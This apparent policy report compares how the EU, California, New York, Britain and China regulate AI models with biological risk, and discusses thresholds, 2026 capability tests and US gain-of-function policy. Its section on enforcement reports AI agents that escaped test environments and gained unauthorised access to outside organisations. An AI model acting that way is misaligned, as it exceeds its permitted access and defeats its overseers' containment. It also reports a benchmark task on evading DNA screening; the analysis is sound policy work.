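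The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel advising the European Commission can issue an alert about a model by simple majority. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or, under Article 93 of the AI Act, ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

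In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health or another public interest, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, so an alarming test result would not be enough by itself. If a company had followed the code, set a high threshold and justified it, officials who disagreed with the threshold might have little legal basis to act. They could argue that the threshold breached the duty to reduce systemic risk, but no court has ruled on that.

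### The dispute over research

The first dispute over enforcing the EU's AI rules is about AI agents that broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

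On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The European Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

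The code supports the Commission's side because it calls for risk assessment throughout development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. The exemption is for work done before a model reaches the market, so a lot may depend on whether each model was already on sale. The Act also denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

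The answer matters for biology too, because companies test for dangerous capabilities before release, often on versions of a model without safeguards. If the exemption is broad, the Act would do little to constrain a company that found an alarming biological capability, withheld the model, and kept using it internally with poor security. Someone could then steal the model and cause the harm that the company withheld it to prevent.

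### Does the Act reach small biological models?

The AI Act almost certainly doesn't apply directly to small biological models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its guidelines give examples of large models that are too narrow to qualify, including one trained with ten times that much computation to model weather patterns or physical systems. None of the examples is biological, but a protein or genome model seems to be similarly narrow. The Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a string of amino acids doesn't serve those purposes.

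The Commission excluded academic work partly on purpose. It changed the threshold after a consultation, explaining that several of its earlier examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The guidelines are not binding, and a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, but few biological tools are that versatile.

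A biological model that qualified as general-purpose would face the safety duties only if it also had systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and training runs in biology are much smaller than frontier runs. The Commission can designate models below that level, but only general-purpose ones. The Act also exempts models that developers create solely for scientific research. The viral-escape model EVEscape is narrow, small and academic, so several of these limits would exclude it.

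The code applies to biological tools indirectly, through the general-purpose models that can operate them. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to consider the other software a model may work with, and list access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk. The developer of an AI agent that could run a viral-design tool would have to consider what the agent might do with it, and might have to block some of those uses. A university that published the tool would have no obligations under the code, and a specialist could still run the tool without an agent.

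### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law mainly requires disclosure. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one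 route to such an incident. It doesn't count information that is already public in a similar form, so it includes a simple version of marginal risk.

California's SB-53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the developer must also publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. It must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

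Under SB 53, officials cannot stop a release, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that commits to withholding any model above a certain threshold would break the law by releasing one, while a developer that promises only that executives will consider the matter carefully could comply with almost any decision. Cautious company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework vague.

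New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version drops that ban. Much of its text now comes from California's law, including the definition of which models it covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue now determines which developers count as large.

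New York remains stricter about incidents, which developers will have to report within 72 hours. The EU's code sets deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. All of these deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident, so they do little about a dangerous capability that a developer finds before anyone has misused it.

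New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's identity and ownership, so it is closer to registration than to a safety review. Penalties for failing to report or for making false statements are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

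The department's wider powers could matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so the department could perhaps require companies to specify in more detail what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. It would probably need a new law to block a release.

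Federal policy could weaken both states' laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

### Britain and the Seoul commitments

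Britain has relied on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models, often before release, with the developers' cooperation and tells them about weaknesses it finds. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release. In July 2024 the government promised legislation to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but repeatedly put off the bill.

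The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, are clearer about withholding models. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

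The Seoul commitments follow much the same logic as the EU's code, but they have no regulator and no penalties. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments probably still encouraged companies to write their policies down. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, though some may have done so because the EU's rules were approaching. They also found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions were making parts of it a legal requirement.

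### China

China's main guidance on these risks is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework identifies the risk that AI could help non-experts design, make or use biological weapons, and its first version advised developers to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. It doesn't specify what result on a test of biological capabilities should lead a developer to withhold a model or limit access to it.

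China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to its public. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service for serious violations. In practice, this gives the government more control over releases than any US state has. But the assessment focuses on prohibited content, and the rules don't cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, such as a laboratory that builds a biological tool for its own research, much as in Europe.

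### How the requirements compare

Developers set their own thresholds for biological risk under every scheme that uses such thresholds, so the differences are mostly in what happens next.

| Scheme | Who sets the threshold? | Who decides on release? | What follows a breach? | Do health benefits count? | Does it provide for limited access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can intervene | The developer must reduce the risk, restrict the model or withhold it; the Commission can restrict the model or fine the developer | Only in a recital | Yes, API access for vetted users is an example of a mitigation |
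| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework | No specific provision | Only if the developer's framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer | The developer | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for reporting failures or false statements | No specific provision | Only if the developer's framework does |
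| Seoul commitments | The developer, with government input where appropriate | The developer | A promise not to develop or deploy the model if mitigations fail; no penalty | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| United Kingdom | No statutory threshold | The developer | No statutory penalty; the AI Security Institute can advise | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| China | No published threshold for biological capability | The developer, but public services need a security assessment | Regulators can suspend a public service that breaks the rules | No specific provision | No specific provision |

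## Which findings should trigger action?

In Europe, California and New York, each developer chooses the level of biological capability at which its own models need stronger safeguards. A government that wanted a common threshold would first have to decide what to measure. It could measure the computing power used to train a model, examine its training data, test what it can do, or estimate its marginal risk.

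A developer knows what computing power and data it will use before training begins, which leaves time to plan safeguards. It can test capability only once it has a model, and to estimate marginal risk it also needs information about rival models and attackers. The information available earliest tends to be the least useful for judging harm. A trigger based on it may be good enough to require a test, but much too crude to justify withholding a vaccine tool.

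### Computing power

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based its reporting requirement on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have exempted every biological model of the time.

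The lower figure also appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, sent to the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024. The centre asked for a risk assessment or a test before release for three kinds of biological model: those trained with more than 10²³ operations, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those whose developers claim a dangerous capability. In *Science* that August, its researchers had asked governments to evaluate models trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*.

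Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and the EU and California use it to decide which general-purpose models their rules cover. For those models, more compute has generally meant more ability, but the link is much weaker in biology. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), compares two well-known protein models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to train, just over the limit in Biden's order. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took about 2.1 × 10²⁰, less than 1/600 as many. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting structures, yet the order would have applied only to AlphaFold 3.

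Small models can also compete with large ones at the same task. On ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks for predicting how mutations affect proteins, a model with only a handful of parameters ranked tenth of the 72 with results, ahead of some much larger protein models.

The Johns Hopkins centre accepted that officials would have to revise the 10²³ figure regularly. This is awkward because there is reason both to raise it, since a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary models as the largest ones grow, and to lower it, since better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

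### Training data

The argument for looking at a developer's data is stronger. Biologists have plenty of genetic sequences but far fewer measurements of what those sequences do, and this shortage limits what biological models can learn. A developer with unusual data on how mutations change a dangerous virus might therefore build a model that nobody else can.

The protein model ESM3 provides some evidence that training data affects a model's capabilities. Its developers compared a version trained without potentially concerning viral proteins with one trained on them. The filtered version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but performed about as well on other proteins.

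Governments could also restrict access to data before anyone trains a model on it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra proposes tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most relevant to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the proposal would mostly affect universities and research institutes.

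A trigger based on training data would miss some dangerous models. Evo would not have set it off, because other scientists added data on human viruses only later, by fine-tuning. A rule would have to cover the people who fine-tune a model, who may be numerous, as well as those who first train it. Officials would also need a way to check what data a model was trained on. The Johns Hopkins centre asked the government to develop tools for this.

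A broad trigger would also catch many useful models. Rivera points out that data linking a virus's genome to the severity of disease could help someone enhance a pathogen, but researchers need the same data to make vaccines and treatments. But a trigger limited to new or secret laboratory data could miss EVEscape, which was trained on existing virus sequences.

### Which capabilities come first

Capability is closer to harm than compute or data, but someone has to decide which capabilities count. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, start from the categories that US policy already uses to decide which laboratory experiments need extra oversight. A 2024 preprint of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, lists seven and asks whether an AI model could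 help with each:

- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- overcoming immunity, including immunity from vaccines
- resisting drugs and other countermeasures, or escaping detection
- making a pathogen more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated pathogen

The list names capabilities instead of particular pathogens because biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, and a model might design something that is on no list. A developer who checked a model only against known pathogens could have false confidence in its safety. Lists of pathogens are easier to follow, however, and Pannu and colleagues would keep them for controlling access to the organisms themselves.

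Within these categories, Pannu and colleagues want testers to start with anything that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a similar outbreak in animals or plants, because testers can't check every model for every possible accident or crime. They reason that toxins and pathogens that don't spread between people do limited harm, however deadly they are to those exposed, while a pandemic may be impossible to stop once it starts. They add that testing for every lesser harm would hold back science and weaken preparation for disease too much.

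This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testing time, but it is less convincing as a rule for releasing models, because a weapon that doesn't spread could still kill thousands of people. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so a company there has duties concerning harms that this approach gives lower priority.

Even a short list of concerning capabilities can be too broad. In its 2024 response, the Johns Hopkins centre listed five capabilities that experts considered particularly concerning. One was using pathogen genomes to model how diseases spread, which epidemiologists do in ordinary outbreaks. In their 2025 paper, Pannu and colleagues considered only one of their examples, designing virus variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated. Their evidence was the study that introduced EVEscape, so their clearest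 example of a dangerous capability came from a tool with an obvious use in vaccine development.

The list also doesn't specify how much help is too much. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set that level, link it to specific safeguards, and announce those safeguards before training and testing the model. But according to the preprint, it is difficult to quantify how much a model must speed up dangerous work to reach that level.

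### Ranking biological tools

The Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and RAND Europe published in September 2025, rates existing tools from the outside. As Zakaria describes, it combines a score for misuse-relevant capabilities with one for maturity and availability. Of the 57 frontier tools, 13 were rated Red ("recommended action"), 15 were rated Amber ("consider action") and the other 29 were marked "no immediate action".

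The index was designed to pick out tools for deeper assessment, and it suits that purpose. It would work badly as a trigger for withholding a model, because availability is part of the score. A dangerous model could get a lower rating because it has not been released, which is when withholding it would do the most good. A developer deciding whether to release a model would do better to look at the capability score alone.

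Ratings also go out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static. It is building a continuously updated version, with a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics the developer enters. RAND does not intend the estimate as a safety certificate.

The other scheme is meant for developers to use on their own tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines four risk levels and recommends stricter access conditions as the level rises. Developers first consider how someone could misuse their type of tool, using scenarios adapted from the CLTR and RAND Europe index. They then consider three factors that could raise the level: whether the model uses new experimental data, whether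 it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across a wide range of organisms.

| Level | Misuse-relevant capability | Example from Carter and Butchello |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
| 2 | Low | A general model of protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, without experimental validation |
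| 3 | Medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses |
| 4 | High | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do |

Assigning a level requires no test suite or computing budget, which suits a small university group. But the levels have no numerical boundaries, and people could disagree about where a tool belongs. EVEscape forecasts immune escape in dangerous viruses, which suggests a high level, but it learned from existing sequences rather than new experiments, which suggests a lower one. A model's level can also change after release. If someone fine-tuned a level 2 genome model on data from dangerous pathogens, it might belong at level 4.

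Carter and Butchello present the levels as a starting point for developers who can't afford a full risk assessment. A good assessment would also consider how likely an attacker is to succeed, but few biologists know enough about weapons programmes to judge this.

### What the 2026 tests measure

Developers can test general-purpose models directly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, produced two of the most detailed tests published in 2026. Both have models work as agents with software tools instead of answering exam questions.

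*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, disguising a sequence so that DNA suppliers' safety screening would miss it, and writing code for a robot that assembles DNA. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software scored the answers from 0 to 1. For comparison, paid biologists with a PhD or similar experience, and at least two years of programming, attempted the same tasks. They had up to five hours for each and could not use AI.

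*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can operate specialised biological models. The agents had to plan how to redesign a viral protein to make it more dangerous, then carry out eight steps of the work on a computer. Cai and colleagues did not publish which virus or property they chose. They tested 15 models, seven of which refused every task, and had 11 experts attempt three of the nine tasks.

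| Test | Task | Experts' average score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench | Design DNA pieces | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| ABC-Bench | Evade screening | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| ABC-Bench | Program a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| ABLE | Plan the work | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| ABLE | Generate protein variants | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ABLE | Choose the best variants | 0.70 | 0.92 |

On ABC-Bench, every model beat the median expert on every task it attempted. In a real laboratory test of one task, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot code to assemble harmless DNA from a commercial kit, while a person described the equipment and passed on error messages. The model succeeded in all three experiments.

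The comparison is probably unfair to the experts. Liu and colleagues made them solve each problem by writing code, although a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with dedicated software or by hand. Some experts lost marks for programming mistakes. A threshold of "better than experts" would therefore depend partly on how the testers chose and equipped the experts.

It also matters whether a threshold uses average scores or complete successes. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of ABLE's eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole job by multiplying the success rates for the steps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four steps, 60% of the time on one, 50% on another and 30% on each of the other two, which gives about 3% overall. A developer could cite the high averages as a reason to restrict the model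 or the 3% as a reason not to. The 3% might be too low for a model working with a skilled person, who could correct its mistakes. It might be too high for a model working alone, because the testers had installed the software and supplied the correct answers to earlier steps.

Small technical faults can also hide a capability. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 at generating variants because it often stopped before finishing. Without those runs, it averaged 0.97, higher than the experts. Anyone who has downloaded the model can rerun it when it stops early.

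Refusals make the results even harder to interpret. Both teams excluded refused attempts from the scores, and three of the eight models on ABC-Bench refused the screening task every time. Their missing scores show that the safeguards worked against that prompt, but they don't show what the models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. A developer who wants to measure capability has to test a version without safeguards.

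Based on their results, Liu and colleagues suggest denying everyone help with evading screening, and offering help with designing and assembling DNA in tiers. The strictest response therefore applies to the capability on which the models scored lowest. That makes sense, because few people have a legitimate reason to evade screening, whereas designing and assembling DNA is everyday laboratory work. But it means that people writing guidelines can't determine the right response from a score alone.

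### Why testers use stand-ins

Neither test involved making anything dangerous. Building a redesigned virus to see whether it was more harmful could cause the outbreak that researchers were trying to prevent, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use harmless stand-ins. The developers of Evo 2, a successor to Evo, used ProteinGym this way in their biosecurity evaluation. The Johns Hopkins centre suggested using data on a virus commonly used in gene therapy to test a model's ability to engineer viruses more generally.

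Proxies are inexpensive, and biologists already know how to use many of them. The centre argued that performance benchmarks could often double as safety tests, since the same score can measure both usefulness and danger, as with EVEscape. It was therefore also willing to rely on developers' own claims, since scientists usually publish evidence that their tools work. But a rule based on claims would presumably encourage developers to claim less. It would also miss abilities that no one advertises, such as evading DNA screening.

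A good proxy score is still a long way from real harm, because it doesn't show that a design would work in a living cell, or that the person using the model has the skills, equipment and patience to make it. In the two studies of novices that Chan and colleagues review, language models helped greatly with tasks on a computer but not significantly in the laboratory, which suggests how wide the gap can be. Newer models may do better, so the laboratory trial can't show that today's models are safe.

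ABLE doesn't close this gap either, because it compares models working alone with experts working alone. Cai and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how much better novices and scientists from other fields do with a model's help.

### Estimating marginal risk

A regulator would ideally want to know a model's marginal risk, because it accounts for everything else that affects the danger. In its simplest form, marginal risk is the increase in the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm the attack would do. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000, and such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The model would then cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the increase could be anything from one in a million to one in 1,000, the estimate would range from 10 to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

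*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), attempts a calculation of this kind, converting the results of capability tests into estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave their own low, middle and high estimates alongside the author's. The report emphasises that the underlying evidence needs to improve. Such an estimate is valuable because it makes people state their assumptions, but a developer under pressure to release a model could choose assumptions that produce a low estimate.

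Another weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the choice of baseline. If each developer compares its model with the best one already available, every release may seem to add little, even if ten releases together add a great deal. The EU's code partly works this way, since it relaxes some duties for a model that is no more capable than one already assessed. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can also lead a company to restrict a capability that people can already get elsewhere for free.

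### Acting without proof

The largest companies have already had to choose a response when their tests were inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combine tighter security for the weights with stronger protection against misuse. That summer, OpenAI began to treat some models as "High" capability in biology. Neither company had proof that its models had crossed the relevant capability threshold.

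Anthropic and OpenAI described their thresholds in words rather than numbers. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic had earlier used a numerical threshold. According to the preprint by Pannu and colleagues, in March 2024 it was a 25% gain in accuracy by non-experts on weapons-related questions, compared with using Google alone, or a similar gain over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets. Crossing it led only to a discussion with experts. A numerical threshold like this is clear but soon goes out of date, because the questions and the older model stop being useful comparisons.

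Under the precautionary approach, a developer acts unless tests show that a model is safe enough, instead of acting only when tests show that it is dangerous. This is reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic and the response is a filter that the company can later remove. It is harder to defend when the response is to withhold the only tool of its kind from vaccine researchers.

ABLE gives some idea of the precaution's effect. Claude Opus 4 refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without ASL-3 safeguards, was one of the two strongest models in the test and scored well above the experts at planning and at choosing variants. This doesn't prove that Anthropic set its threshold in the wrong place, because the threshold concerned help for novices making weapons and ABLE tests protein design. But a company that applies safeguards to only its strongest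 model may still make a good deal of capability available through its next strongest. The filters behind the refusals might also have blocked scientists doing legitimate work on viral proteins.

This approach will also become less informative over time. Once every leading model beats the experts on the available tests, no developer can rule out that its model has crossed the novice threshold, and all will need the safeguards permanently. It will then be more useful to ask whether a model has reached the next level, such as helping experts create something worse than any known pathogen. The classified threshold that US agencies use for hacking ability may have the same problem as models improve.

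### Is it too early to set rules?

Some experts, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, think governments should understand the danger better before they regulate. At an event in August 2024, she said that producing biological weapons is very complicated, whatever information AI can provide, and that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating biological models. The results of the novice trial have since given her argument some support.

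Rivera objects more specifically that there is some agreement about who might misuse language models and how, but little about biological tools. Without such "threat models", it isn't clear which tools need restrictions or who should have access. Some protein designers go further and argue that a design on a computer is not a hazard until someone makes it. Rivera disagrees, because better tools will need less trial and error in the laboratory, but still concludes that restricting access to current biological tools would probably impede legitimate science more than it would improve security.

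Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins centre replied to Ouagrham-Gormley at the same event that governments should listen to what AI developers expect of their next models, and that automated laboratories might one day do the trial and error that now requires an expert. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since a novice may not be able to follow even good guidance.

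Cicero's argument is more persuasive for open-weight models than for others, because a government that waits for proof may get it only after the weights are public.

The objection is also much weaker against a rule that only requires testing. Ouagrham-Gormley wants a better understanding of what the models can do, and few university laboratories will test for dangerous capabilities unless someone asks them to and pays for it. As Pannu and colleagues note, it would be valuable to know if tests found that most biological models can't do anything on the priority list. Developers could then release those models with more confidence.

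Rivera supports rules of this kind despite opposing access restrictions for now. He or she proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, work with scientists to define dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for them. Private developers whose models might have those capabilities would then report to the Commerce Department and let CAISI test the models before release. Federally funded projects would be reviewed starting before the grant is awarded, and this would cover many of the university laboratories that a compute threshold misses.

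## How can public health benefits be weighed against the risk of misuse?

Public funders already have to decide whether research that might save lives is worth the chance that it could help cause a pandemic. In 2012, after a dispute over two bird flu papers, the US government wrote its first policy for reviewing the riskiest pathogen experiments it funds. Its rules are the nearest working precedent for AI models. In 2024 the government asked reviewers to weigh benefits against risks case by case, but in 2026 it replaced that approach with a ban on funding the most dangerous work.

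### Case-by-case review under the 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) puts risky experiments into two categories. Category 1 covers work on listed pathogens and toxins that could reasonably be expected to have one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and whose results someone could misuse with little or no modification. Category 2 covers work expected to produce or use a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more dangerous, or one that has died out in nature. An outcome counts as expected if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, even if they aren't confident it will happen.

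The review starts with the scientist, who must flag the work when applying for funding. If the funder likes the proposal on scientific merit, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution confirms the category, assesses the risks and benefits, and drafts a plan to reduce the risks of doing and publishing the research. For a Category 1 experiment, the funding agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks. A Category 2 experiment also goes to a panel in the agency's parent department, with experts in fields that include vaccines, security and ethics. Officials on the panel must come from offices that don't report directly to the head of the funding agency. The experiment can't start until the agency has approved the plan.

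The panel must be satisfied on seven points, including that the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks, and that no feasible and equally effective method would answer the same scientific question with less risk. The government didn't tell reviewers how many lives saved would justify a given chance of a pandemic, so two panels could easily disagree about whether an experiment's benefits are large enough. Reviewers can more easily judge whether a safer method exists, and sometimes that settles the case without anyone having to put a value on the benefits. A reviewer of an AI model could similarly ask whether vaccine researchers would get nearly as much help from a narrower model, or from the same model on the developer's servers.

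The policy also lists work that typically doesn't need the panel's review, including disease surveillance and the production and testing of vaccines. In an emergency, a department's secretary can suspend the process for 180 days at a time. The policy has one paragraph of voluntary guidance on AI models. It encourages institutions to assess computational research that could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent. The assessment should cover whether to do the research and how to share the results.

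The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a strong step towards preventing accidents and misuse, and noted that it had taken more than two years of dialogue to produce.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research (work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful) in countries of concern such as China, and called for guidance on suspending it elsewhere. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Within two days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, announced that it would no longer accept applications for such work, according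 to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include disrupting immunity and reviving an extinct pathogen, and are similar to the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues want AI developers to test for. The ban applies to any biological agent, since the government has dropped the list of pathogens that Category 1 relied on.

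Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding, but a single government-wide body has to review it first and confirm that it falls outside the ban. The scientist and the institution still have to write a risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. In 2024 the plan was a way to do risky work safely, but now it has to ensure that nobody does the banned work. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

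The government's justification is that the benefits of some research never outweigh the risks, so there is no point in weighing them each time. But reviewers still have to weigh them to decide whether an experiment meets the definition. A footnote to the definition says that some research will contribute to vaccines and other countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society.

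This vagueness bothers some supporters of strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, said that the ways the government might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban itself, saying that shutting down these broad categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

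The most important part of the new policy for AI developers is that its ban exempts purely computational research, even when scientists build a model and use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. When the government replaced the 2024 policy, it dropped the voluntary guidance on AI models. Instead, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. A federally funded laboratory could therefore train a model to design immune-evading viruses and publish the weights without any review under this policy, although it couldn't get federal money to build one of the viruses. The exemption makes sense for a design that stays on the laboratory's own computer, but much less sense for a model that other people can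 download, because the laboratory can't control what they build.

The government was still implementing the ban in late 2026. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November, although another passage sets the guidance deadline in January 2027. Until both are in place, the suspension that began in 2025 continues for research that might fall under the ban. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, told scientists that the agency was still working with the rest of the government on how to implement the policy.

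### A worked comparison

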